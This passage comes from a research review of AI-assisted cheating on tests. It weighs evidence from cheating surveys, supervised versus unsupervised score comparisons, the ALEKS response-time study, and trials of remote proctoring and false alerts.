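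More important for a provider, no students took part, so the false-positive rate, the share of honest candidates whom a check wrongly flags, is unknown. As a rough estimate, suppose an honest candidate gets 60% right on a 40-question test with four options per question. If the 16 mistakes spread evenly over the three wrong options, about five of them, or 13% of the test, will match the planted answers by chance. Someone who copied every answer from a model would match on about 90%, and someone who used AI for ten questions would match on about 13 questions, or a third. Honest mistakes would match more often if the planted option were especially tempting. Shekhar and colleagues advise instructors to use a high match only as a reason for a follow-up, such as a short oral check, and to tell students in advance that the files carry marks.

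Few high-stakes tests give candidates a PDF. A provider that shows questions one at a time in its own test software would have to build an equivalent of the method and measure its effect from scratch. The method is better suited to take-home coursework, which its developers designed it for.

### How long resistance lasts and what it costs

The best model of May 2025 got 68% on Earth Science I, and the best models of November 2026 got full marks on the new exam. If that is a fair guide, questions that rely on models' weakness with figures resist AI for about 18 months. Anyone who starts from published research would have less time, because the models it covers are older. Ga and Chang's were half a year old when their paper came out.

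A provider works much more slowly, as the long redesign of the nursing exam showed, and it still has to pretest each new item. By the time a resistant item enters the bank, its writers will often have designed it against an outdated model. The provider could measure every item again on each new model, as Peh and colleagues propose for AI-permitted tasks. But it would then have to either send live items to an AI company's system or run capable models in-house, and withdraw items that no longer resist AI.

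Questions designed to resist AI also stop working against some tools before others. In Jung's test, the paid model read every chart and the free ones did not. A question that stops only the free tools leaves an advantage to candidates who can pay, and the provider may see fewer cheats without realizing that the remaining ones have better tools.

Whether the item still measures the intended skill depends on the subject. Reading an unfamiliar diagram is part of earth science, so a harder diagram may even improve the test. In an English test, candidates who are good at English but struggle with graphs would lose marks because of the same diagram. An item designed to mislead a hasty model may also mislead hasty students, and Ga and Chang leave the comparison between human and AI errors to later research. A pretest can show whether strong candidates still do better than weak ones on such an item.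 Altered text and marked files avoid this problem for sighted candidates, who see exactly the same question as before.

Blind candidates may not get the same question as others, because these methods change the text stored in the file or on the page, which is what a screen reader speaks. Invisible characters could make the screen reader stumble or spell out words letter by letter. Integrity Shield poses a worse danger, because the screen reader might read out the planted version of the question. The candidate would then choose the planted wrong answer, lose the mark and look like someone who had used AI. Shekhar and colleagues say that their evaluation did not cover screen readers.

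Image-based items have a related problem. A blind candidate needs a description of the figure, and the more complete the description, the less the item depends on sight, for both people and models. Providers could give these candidates an unmarked version of the test or a human reader, but candidates would first have to declare a disability, and only supervision would protect the unmarked version.

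## Surveys, and comparisons of supervised with unsupervised tests

Researchers have surveyed students to estimate how common cheating is, and compared the scores of supervised and unsupervised test-takers to estimate how much supervision changes results. Most of this evidence comes from university courses, where researchers can get the data, and very little comes from admission, licensing or visa tests.

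### How many students admit to cheating

*How Common is Cheating in Online Exams and did it Increase* (Newton and Essex, 2023) pooled 19 survey studies that asked university students whether they had ever cheated in an online exam that counted towards their results. The studies included 25 separate samples and 4,672 students. Overall, 44.7% admitted cheating. The figure was 29.9% in samples from before the Covid-19 pandemic and 54.7% in samples from during it. Newton and Essex searched for studies in the summer of 2022, so none of this cheating involved ChatGPT.

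Part of the increase may come from a change in who answered. Of the 16 samples from before the pandemic, 15 were American and 11 consisted of business students, while the later ones covered many more countries and subjects. One study avoided this problem by asking the same students about both periods, and found a similar jump, from 28.4% to 58.4%. There is also some evidence from behaviour. Topaz and Bahl (2026), in *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance*, cite a count of student requests to Chegg, a homework-help site. In five science and technical subjects, requests rose 196% between April–August 2019 and the same months of 2020. Some of those students presumably just needed help while studying alone at home.

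Students mostly cheated alone. In the seven studies that asked about cheating alone and cheating with others, the most common way of cheating alone was on average 23 percentage points more common than the most common way of cheating with others. When surveys listed possible reasons for cheating, students usually chose having the opportunity. Both findings matter for AI because a candidate can use it alone whenever nobody is watching.

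The surveys do not show a sharp rise in admitted cheating since 2022. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) summarises two studies of school pupils in which admitted cheating was already high before ChatGPT and has stayed about the same since. It also cites surveys of university students that used special methods to encourage honest answers, in which between 20% and 34% said they had used AI to cheat. It is unclear from the surveys whether these students did so once or regularly.

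### Why self-reports mislead

The first difficulty is that many students don't respond. Newton and Essex could calculate a response rate for only ten of their 25 samples, and the average was 56%. If 56% of students respond and 30% of them admit cheating, the true rate could be anywhere from 17%, if none of the others cheated, to 61%, if all of them did. Newton and Essex think non-response usually leads to under-counting. Male and younger students are more likely to cheat and less likely to volunteer for surveys.

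Students who do answer may lie, because universities punish cheating severely. In one study that Newton and Essex cite, students admitted to far more contract cheating, which means getting someone else to do the work, when they had an incentive to tell the truth. Another remedy is the randomised response technique. In a simple version, each student privately flips a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. No single "yes" incriminates anyone, but the researcher can still recover the overall rate, since

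share answering yes = 0.5 + 0.5 × share who cheated

If 65% answer yes, about 30% cheated. The margin of error is about twice that of a direct question to the same number of people. None of the 19 studies used this technique or rewarded honesty.

Denial also seems common with AI. Rismanchian and colleagues describe an earlier study, also led by Rismanchian, that checked the work of 70 undergraduates for signs that AI had done most of it. More than half of the students with clear signs of AI use denied it. Some of those denials may have been true, since the researchers inferred AI use from behaviour and text. But if half of all cheats deny it and 30% of students in a survey admit cheating, the true rate is 60%. Asking students to declare their AI use does not solve the problem either. The limited evidence Ansari found suggests that many students do not complete these declarations even when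 they are required.

Steger, Schroeders and Wilhelm tested how well different signs predict cheating. They gave 315 people a knowledge test online without supervision and then a supervised test in a laboratory. The best predictors came from the test answers and records of how people worked through the test. Traditional self-report indicators did not predict cheating.

The wording of the questions creates an error in the other direction. Most surveys ask whether a student has *ever* cheated, whereas a test provider needs to know how many candidates cheat at one sitting. Suppose each student has taken ten online exams and 30% have cheated at least once. If every student has the same chance of cheating in each exam, that chance is only about 3.5%, because 0.965 multiplied by itself ten times is about 0.7. The survey result would be identical if the same students cheated every time, but the rate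 per exam would then be 30%.

Researchers can also measure cheating by setting a trap instead of asking candidates. In 2014–15, researchers running an exam for an open online course built a website that listed all the exam questions, with a button to show the answers, and recorded which candidates clicked it. They combined these records with a check on the originality of written answers and estimated that about 30% of candidates had cheated. Newton and Essex find it somewhat reassuring that this is close to their pre-pandemic survey figure of 29.9%. But the trap measured cheating in one exam, while the surveys asked about cheating at any time, so the match may be a coincidence. The surveys give providers good evidence that a large minority of students will cheat when it is easy, but poor evidence of how many cheated in any particular test.

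### Scores before AI

Comparing scores does not rely on what students admit. Steger also led a 2020 meta-analysis that pooled 49 studies, with more than 100,000 test takers, of ability tests taken with and without supervision. According to Topaz and Bahl's summary, people scored 0.20 standard deviations higher without supervision, and the advantage was concentrated in tasks whose answers are easy to find online.

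A gap of 0.20 standard deviations is small for one person but can affect how many candidates pass. If scores are normally distributed and half of candidates pass under supervision, it would raise the pass rate to 58% without supervision. The average also hides differences between tasks. *Effects of Proctoring on Online Intelligence Measurement* found no overall effect of supervision on scores, but the effect depended on the kind of test. The memory test did not measure quite the same thing with and without supervision, whereas the reasoning test did. The paper's conclusion was that supervision was crucial for tasks like memory, where cheating is easy, and less so for complex ones. That advice is unlikely to hold now, because current AI systems can answer the complex questions that a search engine could not.

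Larger gaps have appeared in individual courses. Dendir and Maxwell (2020), in *Cheating in online courses*, studied two online courses that began recording students by webcam during exams and otherwise stayed the same. Topaz and Bahl report that, among the 648 students, average scores were 18.6 percentage points lower with the webcam in economics and 13.5 points lower in geography. Dendir and Maxwell attributed the difference to the camera deterring cheating. However, they compared different students in different terms, and they acknowledged that the stress of being recorded could have lowered some scores.

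### The dispute over Chan and Ahn's study

*Unproctored online exams provide meaningful assessment of student learning* (Chan and Ahn, 2023) compares the same students' scores on supervised and unsupervised exams, using data from almost 2,000 students in 18 courses at Iowa State University. The university moved its courses online halfway through the term in March 2020, so many students took supervised exams in person and then unsupervised ones at home, with the same teachers.

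They argue that an exam should separate students who have learned the material from those who have not, so they judge the online exams by whether the same students come out on top. A teacher can correct a general rise in scores by moving the grade boundaries. On this measure, the online exams did fairly well. The correlation between students' in-person and online scores averaged 0.59 and was positive in every course. When every exam in a term was in person, the correlation between scores in the two halves of the term was 0.74, which is roughly the highest figure anyone could have expected for the online exams.

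Chan and Ahn then looked for signs of cheating. If weak students cheat most, their online scores should rise the most, and their earlier scores should predict their online scores poorly. The line relating the two sets of scores would then be flatter at the bottom than at the top, but it was straight. They concluded that cheating was either uncommon or did little to raise scores, perhaps because students who have not studied cannot find the right answers in their notes in time. They also acknowledged that practically everyone might have cheated.

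In a published response, *The validity of unproctored online exams is undermined by cheating*, Newton (2023) cited figures from the original paper's supplement. Online scores were 0.4 standard deviations higher than in-person scores, and 0.7 higher on multiple-choice questions. Newton thought cheating was the simplest explanation and recommended avoiding unsupervised online exams.

In *Reply to Newton*, Chan and Ahn (2023) went back to their data and found other reasons for the higher scores. Five courses had dropped open-ended questions or greatly increased the share of multiple-choice questions when they went online. Two more had officially allowed notes, and eight had given students much longer to take the exam, from 12 hours to a week. Chan and Ahn again stressed the correlation over the averages.

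The data do not show how much of the rise was due to cheating, because the format, the teaching and the supervision all changed in the same month. The purpose of the scores determines whether the correlation matters more than the average. A professor who grades one class can move the grade boundaries, as Chan and Ahn suggest. A licensing body has a fixed pass mark and may test some candidates at home and others in a centre. If half pass in the centre, about 66% would pass at home if scores there were 0.4 standard deviations higher, and about 76% if they were 0.7 higher. Raising the pass mark for home candidates would restore the overall pass rate, but honest candidates at home would then have to do better than candidates in the centre to pass.

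A fairly high correlation is also compatible with a good deal of cheating. Suppose that 15% of students had online scores that were spread like everyone else's but were unrelated to what they knew. A correlation of 0.74 would then fall to 0.85 × 0.74, or 0.63, which is what Chan and Ahn found in the nine courses for which they also had data from an ordinary term. The fall from 0.74 was not statistically significant, and the disruption of the lockdown could explain all of it. The result is consistent with no cheating, but also with cheating by about one student in seven.

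In Steger's meta-analysis, a few studies had tested the same people with and without supervision, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.58. Steger's team interpreted this as a considerable change in the ranking, while Chan and Ahn found almost the same correlation encouraging. Steger's interpretation is more relevant to a university that admits the top 10%, because even moderate changes in ranking affect who gets in.

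The best counter-example is *Comparing proctored and unproctored cognitive ability testing in high stakes personnel selection*, in which 537 candidates for the Norwegian Armed Forces took an adaptive ability test at home and supervised tests before and during selection. The home test agreed with the supervised tests about as well as the supervised tests agreed with each other, with no significant difference. Candidates who expect a supervised test later have less reason to cheat at home, so the result supports unsupervised screening followed by a supervised test more than it supports home testing alone.

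At least one study has used AI to test the argument that cheating does not help unprepared students. In *Students' Use of Generative AI Tools in Multiple Choice Exams*, researchers let each of two groups in a graduate statistics course use AI on one of two midterms and recorded the students' screens. Access to AI was associated with higher scores, but only for students who had prepared adequately. That fits Chan and Ahn's explanation, but the pattern may not last, because the models of late 2026 that scored full marks on the Korean entrance exam leave much less for the student to add. In an economics class at Brown University in spring 2026, the correlation between scores on a take-home midterm and a supervised final was only 0.06, though Topaz and Bahl note that a final on largely different material could also produce a low correlation.

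### Response times on the ALEKS placement test

The largest study since ChatGPT's release uses data from ALEKS, a maths learning and testing platform owned by the publisher McGraw Hill. More than 400 American universities use its placement test to decide which maths course new students start in. A student who places too low may take longer to graduate and pay more tuition, so the test is high-stakes, though less so than a licensing exam. Some students sit the 30-question test in a campus test centre with human proctors, and others sit it remotely with no live supervision.

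Rismanchian and colleagues did not know who had used AI, so they looked for its effects by comparing two kinds of problem. Word problems consist entirely of text, which a student can easily give to a chatbot. Graph problems require the student to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen, which made AI much harder to use on them. If students were getting faster at maths, or if the platform had changed, they should solve both kinds faster. If they were using AI, they should speed up more on word problems, and only when unsupervised.

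One of the authors sorted 100 problems by hand. An AI classifier then sorted the rest, having agreed with the author on 86% of the sample. Problems that fitted neither kind were left out. This gave 70 items and about 12.2 million response times, 4.5 million from supervised sessions and 7.7 million from unsupervised ones. The researchers fitted the same regression to each set:

average log time = item effect + quarter effect + β × (word problem) × (quarters since ChatGPT)

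The item effect accounts for some problems always taking longer than others. The quarter effect accounts for anything that speeds up or slows down all problems in a given three-month period, such as a weaker intake of students. "Word problem" is 1 for word problems and 0 for graph problems, and the last factor is zero until ChatGPT's release and then rises by one each quarter. The coefficient β measures how much faster word problems became in each quarter after the release, relative to graph problems. Because the times are in logarithms, the formula expresses changes as percentages.

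Without supervision, β was −0.0112 per quarter, a relative fall of 11.6% over eleven quarters (e^−0.123 = 0.884). With supervision, β was practically zero, with a standard error of 0.0014, so a total change of more than about 3% in either direction is unlikely.

The researchers obtained the correct-answer results from a separate, much smaller set of data. ALEKS is adaptive, so a change in the candidates also changes which questions they see. To avoid this, the researchers used only the one question in each session that the system picks at random, which left 6,698 supervised and 3,223 unsupervised answers from mid-2020 to the end of 2025. In the regression, they replaced log time with the log of the odds of a correct answer (the chance of getting it right divided by the chance of getting it wrong). The table shows how word problems changed relative to graph problems over the eleven quarters.

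| Outcome | Supervised in a test centre | Unsupervised |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | about 0% | −11.6% (95% interval −16.3% to −6.5%) |
| Odds of a correct answer | −25% (95% interval −44% to −2%) | +85% |

Suppose 60% of students used to get a typical word problem right (odds of 1.5). If nothing else changed, about 53% would now get it right under supervision (odds of about 1.13), and about 74% without supervision (odds of about 2.8). Rismanchian and colleagues attribute the fall to students relying on AI while studying and so learning less, and the rise to students using AI during the test. They found no other explanation that fits all the results.

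For a test provider, the difference between the two columns matters more than either column alone. In the Rasch model, the log-odds of a correct answer equal ability minus difficulty, so both changes can be read in logits. Relative to graph problems, word problems appeared to become about 0.3 logits harder in test centres and 0.6 logits easier at home. The same item now appears to have two difficulties, about 0.9 logits apart, though the gap could be anywhere from roughly 0.3 to 1.5 logits if the two estimates are independent. A provider that calibrated word problems on a mixture of supervised and unsupervised answers would get a difficulty that is wrong for both groups.

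### How far to trust the ALEKS results

The response-time result is the stronger of the two. When the researchers pretended that ChatGPT had come out in 2018, 2019, 2020 or 2021, they found no effect. Starting the effect up to three quarters later made it somewhat larger. Modelling the change as a single step at ChatGPT's release gave a fall of 5.7%, while modelling it as gradual gave falls of between 10.9% and 12.0%. For supervised tests, every version gave an estimate within half a percent of zero.

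The fall of 11.6% is an average over all unsupervised candidates, most of whom may have worked honestly. If AI halved the time on a problem, about 18% of the answers to word problems would have to come from AI to produce this fall. If AI cut the time to a quarter, 9% would be enough. Candidates who copied a question into a chatbot, waited and checked the answer might save no time, and the method would miss them. The study therefore gives good evidence that AI changed behaviour in the unsupervised test, but no firm estimate of how many candidates used it.

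The correct-answer results rest on fewer than 10,000 answers. The fall in the supervised group is barely statistically significant (p = 0.037), and it misses the usual threshold when the researchers model the change as a single step. A change in who took the test could also explain part of the effect. Students who read English poorly lose more marks on word problems than on graph problems, so if more of them took the supervised version after 2022, the relative score on word problems would fall there even if AI played no part. The regression cannot rule this out because it does not adjust for individual students. To explain both results, though, the share of weak readers would have to have risen in the supervised group and fallen in the unsupervised one.

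Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, and the fifth has been an intern there. The finding that unsupervised scores have become less trustworthy does not make the company's product, ALEKS, look good, but the advice to use more AI-resistant problems might, since ALEKS already has many of them. Other researchers have to request the data from the team.

The study also compared a staffed test centre with no live supervision, so it gives no evidence on remote proctoring, whose accuracy researchers have to test separately. A provider that moves candidates from home to a centre can draw on this study, but one that adds a webcam cannot assume the same result.

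The method may not work for much longer. It needs a kind of problem that AI does not help with, and Rismanchian and colleagues expect the set of such problems to change as AI systems learn to read images and operate a computer. The data end in 2025, and the best models have since started to read exam charts reliably. Once candidates use AI on graph problems too, they will answer both kinds faster and β will shrink towards zero, even if cheating is increasing. A provider that repeats the analysis in 2027 and finds no effect could not conclude that its unsupervised test is safe. It could still compare supervised and unsupervised sessions, provided that the candidates in the two settings are similar.

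### A Norwegian course that moved its exam into a hall

The effect of supervision on a written exam is harder to isolate. *Assessment Validity in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) covers 1,066 students who took a compulsory course on organisation and leadership at UiT The Arctic University of Norway over five years. From 2021 to 2024, students wrote the exam at home and could use any source, including AI. In 2025, the university moved the exam to a supervised hall and banned all aids. The syllabus, the lead examiner and the type of question stayed the same.

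Between about 3% and 6% of students failed in the four take-home years, compared with 18.4% in 2025. Yearly groups ranged from 179 to 263 students, so chance is unlikely to explain such a large increase. The shares of B and C grades fell, while the share of A grades hardly changed. The researchers suggest that AI had been helping weak students pass, while strong students did not need it. The take-home exam allowed AI, so students could have used it this way without breaking any rules.

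They also list other reasons why more students might fail in an exam hall. The new exam had a tighter time limit, and students could no longer look up facts or concepts. Some students were probably more anxious. The markers knew which format they were marking and had discussed the risk of punishing the 2025 students for less polished prose, but no one can tell whether they corrected for it by the right amount.

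The results from earlier years are a more serious problem for the AI explanation. Students in 2021 and most of 2022 had no ChatGPT, yet their failure rate was already in the same low range. If weak students had passed in 2024 only because of AI, we would expect more students to have failed before ChatGPT was released. The pattern fits better with a take-home exam that was easy to pass even without AI. Students in 2025 may also have learned less because they had used AI throughout their studies, as Rismanchian and colleagues suspect for maths. A supervised, closed-book exam in the same course before 2022 would have helped to separate these explanations, but the university did not hold one.

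## Trials of remote proctoring

The value of remote proctoring depends on how many cheats it catches and how many honest candidates it accuses. Researchers can measure both best when they know who cheated, so the most useful evidence comes from trials in which they asked some participants to cheat.

### The steps of a remotely proctored test

Duolingo (2025) describes in its technical manual how it proctors the Duolingo English Test, which people take at home mainly to apply to universities. Candidates install Duolingo's app, which blocks other programs, and hold an identity document up to the webcam. A phone or tablet films their computer and keyboard from a second angle. Nobody watches live, but at least two proctors independently review the recordings after the test. Software flags suspicious moments for them, and difficult cases go to a senior colleague. Duolingo releases scores only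 after this review, which takes up to 48 hours. Candidates can appeal against some rejections within 72 hours.

Other providers arrange the steps differently. The live proctors of the home IELTS first train in mock sessions with planted breaches, according to Lee and colleagues. EnglishScore, a phone-based English test that mainly serves employers, has candidates film a full circle around the room. Most remote tests use some or all of these steps:

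| Step | What happens | Threat it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Staff or software compare a document with the candidate's face | Impersonation |
| Room scan | The candidate films the surroundings | Notes, devices or helpers in the room |
| Locked browser or app | The software blocks other programs, copying and screen sharing | AI or human help through the computer, and theft of items |
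| Recording | Cameras, microphone and software record the session | Help during the test, or a stand-in taking over |
| Automatic flags | Software marks unusual gaze, sound or typing, or a second face | Cheating that a proctor might overlook |
| Human review | A proctor decides whether a flag has an innocent explanation | False accusations |
| Score hold | The provider withholds the result until it has finished checking | A false score reaching a university or employer |

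### Trials with instructed cheats

*On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio* (Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues, 2021) describes a mock exam that 30 computer science students at the University of Twente in the Netherlands were paid to sit during the pandemic. Proctorio, a browser extension, recorded them and gave each session a suspicion score from 0 to 100. The researchers asked six students to cheat using methods they chose themselves, five to act nervously and 19 to behave as usual. Six staff members then reviewed the recordings without knowing the students' roles.

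The software flagged none of the six cheats and none of the 24 honest students. The staff caught one cheat and wrongly suspected one honest student. With so few participants, these rates are very uncertain. The results are compatible with a true detection rate of up to 46% for the software and a true false-positive rate between about 0.1% and 21% for the staff.

Another of the trial's results is harder to attribute to chance. The researchers knew which six students had cheated, and adjusted Proctorio's settings for each one to see whether any combination would put that student in the top fifth of suspicion scores, the group another Dutch university advised its teachers always to check by hand. No combination worked for three of the six, so better settings would not have helped to catch them.

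The human reviewers depended heavily on the software, watching a whole recording only if its suspicion score was above 30 and otherwise looking at highlighted moments or a sample. They found complete recordings too boring to concentrate on. Some room scans were blurred, and some identity pictures were too unclear for the student to be recognised.

The conditions favoured the cheats, who had far more technical skill than most candidates, could consult one another and risked no punishment. Proctorio's spokesperson referred the technology news site Motherboard to three other studies with larger samples, but none was a controlled experiment. Proctoring software has also changed since then. Duolingo, for example, says it built its own app because tests using ordinary browsers with extensions had become increasingly vulnerable.

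*Testing Proctors Miss More Than 90% of Cheating Attempts* (2026), a press release from the American exam security company Caveon, gives more recent figures. Caveon's undercover candidates sat more than 100 real certification and licensing exams, some remotely and some in test centres, and broke rules according to a script. Proctors missed more than 90% of the attempts. At home, 91% of the candidates used notes unnoticed, and 60% finished the exam with another person in the room. Just over half used a phone, and 96% of those photographed items without being noticed. In test centres, 52% got a phone into the room. When proctors noticed something, they usually gave a warning and let the exam continue.

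Caveon sells a monitoring system as an alternative to conventional proctoring, so these results support its sales pitch. Its clients hire it to look for weaknesses, and their exams may not be typical. *When the Secret Shopper Sits for the Exam*, by Caveon's marketing chief, Foster, reports the same percentages from a 2024 conference, so the data are older than the press release. It also describes a remote session in which the proctor noticed two of an undercover candidate's nine violations and responded to both with only a warning. Caveon did not compare these candidates with honest ones, so its figures give no false-positive rate.

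### The missing trials of AI help

Since 2023, no public trial appears to have told some candidates to use AI under remote proctoring and then reported how many of them the proctors caught and how many honest candidates they accused. *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (2024), a research review, noted that there was little peer-reviewed evidence on how well remote proctoring detects cheating of any kind. Providers therefore have to judge the threat of AI cheating from older trials that did not include it.

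Caveon's phone results offer some guidance on AI cheating, because a candidate with an unnoticed phone can use an AI system. But a few photographs take less time than getting help throughout a test, and Caveon's results cannot show whether proctors are more likely to detect such repeated use. If each use carried an independent 4% chance of detection, a candidate who used a phone for 20 items would have a 56% chance of being detected (1 − 0.96^20).

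The closest thing to a trial of AI help is an exercise that Duolingo describes in an undated blog post. The company hired former spies, who tried false documents, deepfakes and help from people or ChatGPT. Their tests were mixed in with real ones, and Duolingo's security team did not know which were which. Duolingo reports that its test withstood every attack, but does not say how many attempts the former spies made. If there were 30 and all failed, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 10%. Duolingo also credits the former spies with finding areas for improvement, but does not name them.

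In another case, reported by Inside Higher Ed, two staff members at Polk State College paid an outside company to take a remotely proctored exam for one of them. The exam began after an identity check by the proctoring company Honorlock, and the stand-in earned an A. The college's firewall blocked the same approach on the college's own computers. One success cannot show how often such fraud works, but this one shows that an identity check does not guarantee who answers the questions.

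### Deterrence without detection

Proctoring can deter cheating even if it rarely catches anyone, provided that candidates think it might. Bergmans and colleagues compared it to a placebo for this reason. *Examining the Examiners* (2021) surveyed about 100 students who had taken proctored exams. Of these, 63% agreed that proctoring made them less likely to cheat, but 60% thought cheating was still possible. Teachers were less convinced. In *Educators' Perspectives of Using (or Not Using) Online Exam Proctoring* (2023), only 11 of 26 who used the software thought it made cheating less likely.

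Scores also provide some evidence. Bergmans and colleagues summarise a study by Vazquez and colleagues of 974 economics students. Unsupervised students scored 11% to 15% higher than students with a proctor in the room, but in an online course they scored only 5% and 0.8% higher than remotely proctored students. Remote proctoring may have deterred fewer students from cheating than a proctor in the room did, or the online students may have had fewer chances to work together in the first place. Any deterrent effect could also fade as candidates learn how little proctors notice.

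### Whether human reviewers reject false alerts

Providers usually answer concerns about false flags by pointing out that people make the final decision. Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee (2025), in *When Machines Mislead*, tested this safeguard at Duolingo, where they work. The company's software measures how long candidates hold each key and pause between keys, because people type differently when copying a text than when composing one. At the threshold used in the study, the software flags an estimated 1% of candidates who aren't copying. Proctors are supposed to look for independent evidence in the video before they uphold an alert.

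The researchers chose 170 sessions in which neither the software nor the proctors had found a problem. They added false copy-typing alerts and mixed these sessions into the proctors' normal work without telling them. The proctors rejected only half of the alerts. In the other half, the alert alone seems to have made innocent behaviour look suspicious.

Duolingo then removed irregular typing from its guidelines as a reason to uphold an alert and told proctors to reject alerts if the video showed nothing suspicious. A few months later, the researchers repeated the experiment with 170 new sessions, and proctors rejected 71% of the false alerts. The table shows the share they upheld.

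| Candidates | Original guidelines | Revised guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| All | 50% | 29% |
| American, Canadian and French | 32% | 13% |
| Chinese | 82% | 29% |
| Indian | 60% | 42% |

Out of 100,000 honest candidates, a 1% false alarm rate would produce 1,000 alerts, and a single proctor following the new guidelines would uphold about 290. If a second proctor also had to agree, and the two made independent mistakes, 84 would remain. In practice, both proctors see the same alert and the same video, so the number is probably higher. The experiment may also have been easier than real work, because the software had rated its sessions as very unlikely to involve copying, whereas false alarms in real exams come from sessions the software has rated as suspicious.

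Proctors also rejected more of the genuine alerts (13% instead of 9%). Nobody knows how many of the candidates in the rejected alerts had cheated. The new guidelines therefore protect honest candidates better, but may let more cheats through.

### Who gets wrongly flagged

The gaps between nationalities in Duolingo's experiment are large, but each group had only 15 to 30 candidates in each round. Under the revised guidelines, the difference between Chinese and Western candidates was no longer statistically significant, but the difference between Indian and Western candidates was. The researchers suggest that a mismatch between proctors and candidates may be the cause. About 46% of the proctors come from the Americas and 24% from Europe, but only 13% from Asia.

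Belzak, Burstein and von Davier (2025), in *Evaluating Fairness in AI-Assisted Remote Proctoring*, found a similar pattern in proctors' decisions about rule violations. Proctors were less likely to find violations by candidates of similar nationality to their own than by other candidates. Gender and age made no difference. The researchers also found signs that decisions based on AI signals were less biased than those based on human judgement alone, though they wanted more evidence. There is reason for caution, because the differences in the false-alert experiment appeared in how people judged an AI signal.

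Skin colour can also affect whether the software detects a face at all. If the developers trained it on too few dark-skinned faces, it may fail to detect a candidate in full view. EnglishScore's software pauses the test and takes a photograph whenever it detects no face, so such a failure would interrupt an honest candidate and create a record of apparent violations. Lee and colleagues cite two studies from 2022 that raised concerns about racial bias in proctoring tools. They believe many commercial systems have improved since then, but that the problem remains. Foley & Lardner's *Watching the Watchers* (2022), a law firm's summary of an audit of such software, concludes that the programs have not kept up with the demands of fair and secure remote exams.

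The evidence on disabled candidates consists mostly of warnings. Lee and colleagues point out that gaze tracking may flag people with involuntary eye movements. Duolingo lists looking away from the screen among its reasons for cancelling a test, though it offers adjustments to candidates who document a need. None of the trials described here measured how often proctors or software wrongly flag disabled people, so providers cannot assume that an average false-positive rate applies to disabled candidates.

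### Anxiety and technical failure

Remote proctoring can also affect honest candidates whom nobody flags. *Video Surveillance of Online Exam Proctoring* (Woldeab and Brothen, 2021) surveyed 237 American undergraduates who had taken exams with Proctorio and found that they felt anxious and feared false accusations. In an experiment by Karim and colleagues, which Bergmans and colleagues summarise, 30% of participants withdrew from a proctored online test and 19% from an unproctored one. Some of those who withdrew may have planned to cheat, while others may have disliked the camera. Other candidates could find a home test less stressful than a test centre because the room is familiar and they do not have to travel.

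In Erasmus Magazine's *You're guilty until proven innocent*, a student at a Dutch university described having to show both ears to the webcam, which a Muslim fellow student had hated doing. Duolingo now also scans candidates' ears for hidden devices. Such a check addresses a real threat, but it is more intrusive for candidates who wear a headscarf.

Technical problems are common even in small trials. Four of the 30 Twente students had to contact the help desk before they could start, and some students had to restart, so the records cover 40 attempts. Erasmus Magazine's *Proctoring should only go wrong once every thousand exams* describes how a technical fault disrupted a maths exam for first-year economics students. Duolingo gives candidates up to three free attempts if the app ends a test automatically, for instance after a technical error. But interruptions can also be part of an attempt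 to cheat, so its reviewers consider how often and when they occur. An honest candidate with a poor internet connection may therefore look more suspicious than one with a good connection.

### What providers' security reports count

EnglishScore (2026) reports 13 million downloads and more than 6 million completed tests, but not how many cases were flagged, rejected or missed. The level of checking varies within the product. Checking a candidate against an official document is an optional extra for institutions, and staff review the photographs only if the candidate wants a certificate or shares the score. Independent specialists test the apps and servers for security flaws every year, but these tests do not look for candidates who get help.

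Duolingo's manual lists many rates that the company monitors, including rule violations, cheating, identity problems and disagreements between proctors. It does not give the figures, though the company has a separate security report. Several of these rates measure consistency. In a blog post, Duolingo says that its proctors now agree with one another more than they used to, and that about 90% agreed with its plagiarism software when the software found a match.

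However, proctors can agree with each other and still be wrong. Duolingo trains proctors with a tool that treats the majority's decision as the right answer. Under the original guidelines, proctors upheld 82% of the false alerts about Chinese candidates, so a majority vote would often have been wrong. Similarly, when proctors usually agree with software, the software may be right or the proctors may be deferring to it.

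Even a published count of rejected tests would not solve the problem, because

rejected tests = cheats × share caught + honest candidates × false-positive rate

The number of tests a provider rejects does not show how well it detects cheating. Suppose it rejects 2,000 of 100,000 tests. There may have been exactly 2,000 cheats, all of whom it caught. Or it may have caught 1,100 of 10,000 cheats, missing 89% of them, and rejected 900 honest candidates.

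Many rejected candidates did not intend to cheat. Times Higher Education's *How to avoid Duolingo English Test broken rules* (2026) says that most rule violations are honest mistakes. Percentages of recorded violations are also hard to interpret. The proctoring company Honorlock reports in *13 ways to prevent cheating on online tests* that 71% of its violations involve phones or other devices. That may mean that most cheats use devices, or that its software is good at finding them.

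A provider can measure separately how many cheats it misses and how many honest people it flags by planting cases in its own test. For the first, it instructs some people to cheat. For the second, it recruits volunteers whom researchers observe in person. Caveon's trials did only the first. Lee and colleagues already recommend secret tests of proctors' vigilance, so the method would not be new to the industry.

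### Whether layered checks are enough

Duolingo's strongest argument is that no single safeguard has to catch everyone. If three checks each miss half of all cheats, and their misses are unrelated, together they miss only one in eight. But different checks often miss the same people. Foster notes that some cheating, including the use of AI on a device out of the camera's view, leaves no visual sign, so gaze tracking, video recording and a proctor may all miss it. At Twente, the reviewers mainly looked at what the software flagged, so they could easily repeat its mistakes.

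Each layer also adds false alarms. Five independent checks that each wrongly flag 1% of honest candidates would together flag 4.9%. If proctors upheld 29% of those flags, 1.4% of honest candidates would fail the review. Human review reduces this harm only if proctors are willing to overrule the software.

Providers also disagree about when a person should watch. Duolingo argues that proctors make better decisions with a complete recording, which they can pause and replay. Lee and colleagues, writing for a company that sells a live-proctored test, prefer live supervision plus a recording, because a live proctor can step in before a candidate steals many items. Both arguments are reasonable, but live proctors often watch several candidates at once, and the Twente reviewers soon lost concentration when watching recordings. A trial could compare the two methods by staging the same kinds of cheating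 under each.

Checks that do not rely on the camera are more promising against AI help, because typing rhythm and the text of an answer may give away a candidate who looks normal on video. Duolingo's false-alert experiment tested how proctors respond to such signals, but it did not measure how many real cases of copying the software catches.

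## Experiments on recognising AI-written answers

Test providers can check an essay for AI use by analysing the text, examining the record of how the candidate typed it, or asking the marker's opinion. Researchers have tested each method on answers whose origin they knew, which lets them count missed cases and, if they include human writing, false alarms.

### How each method works

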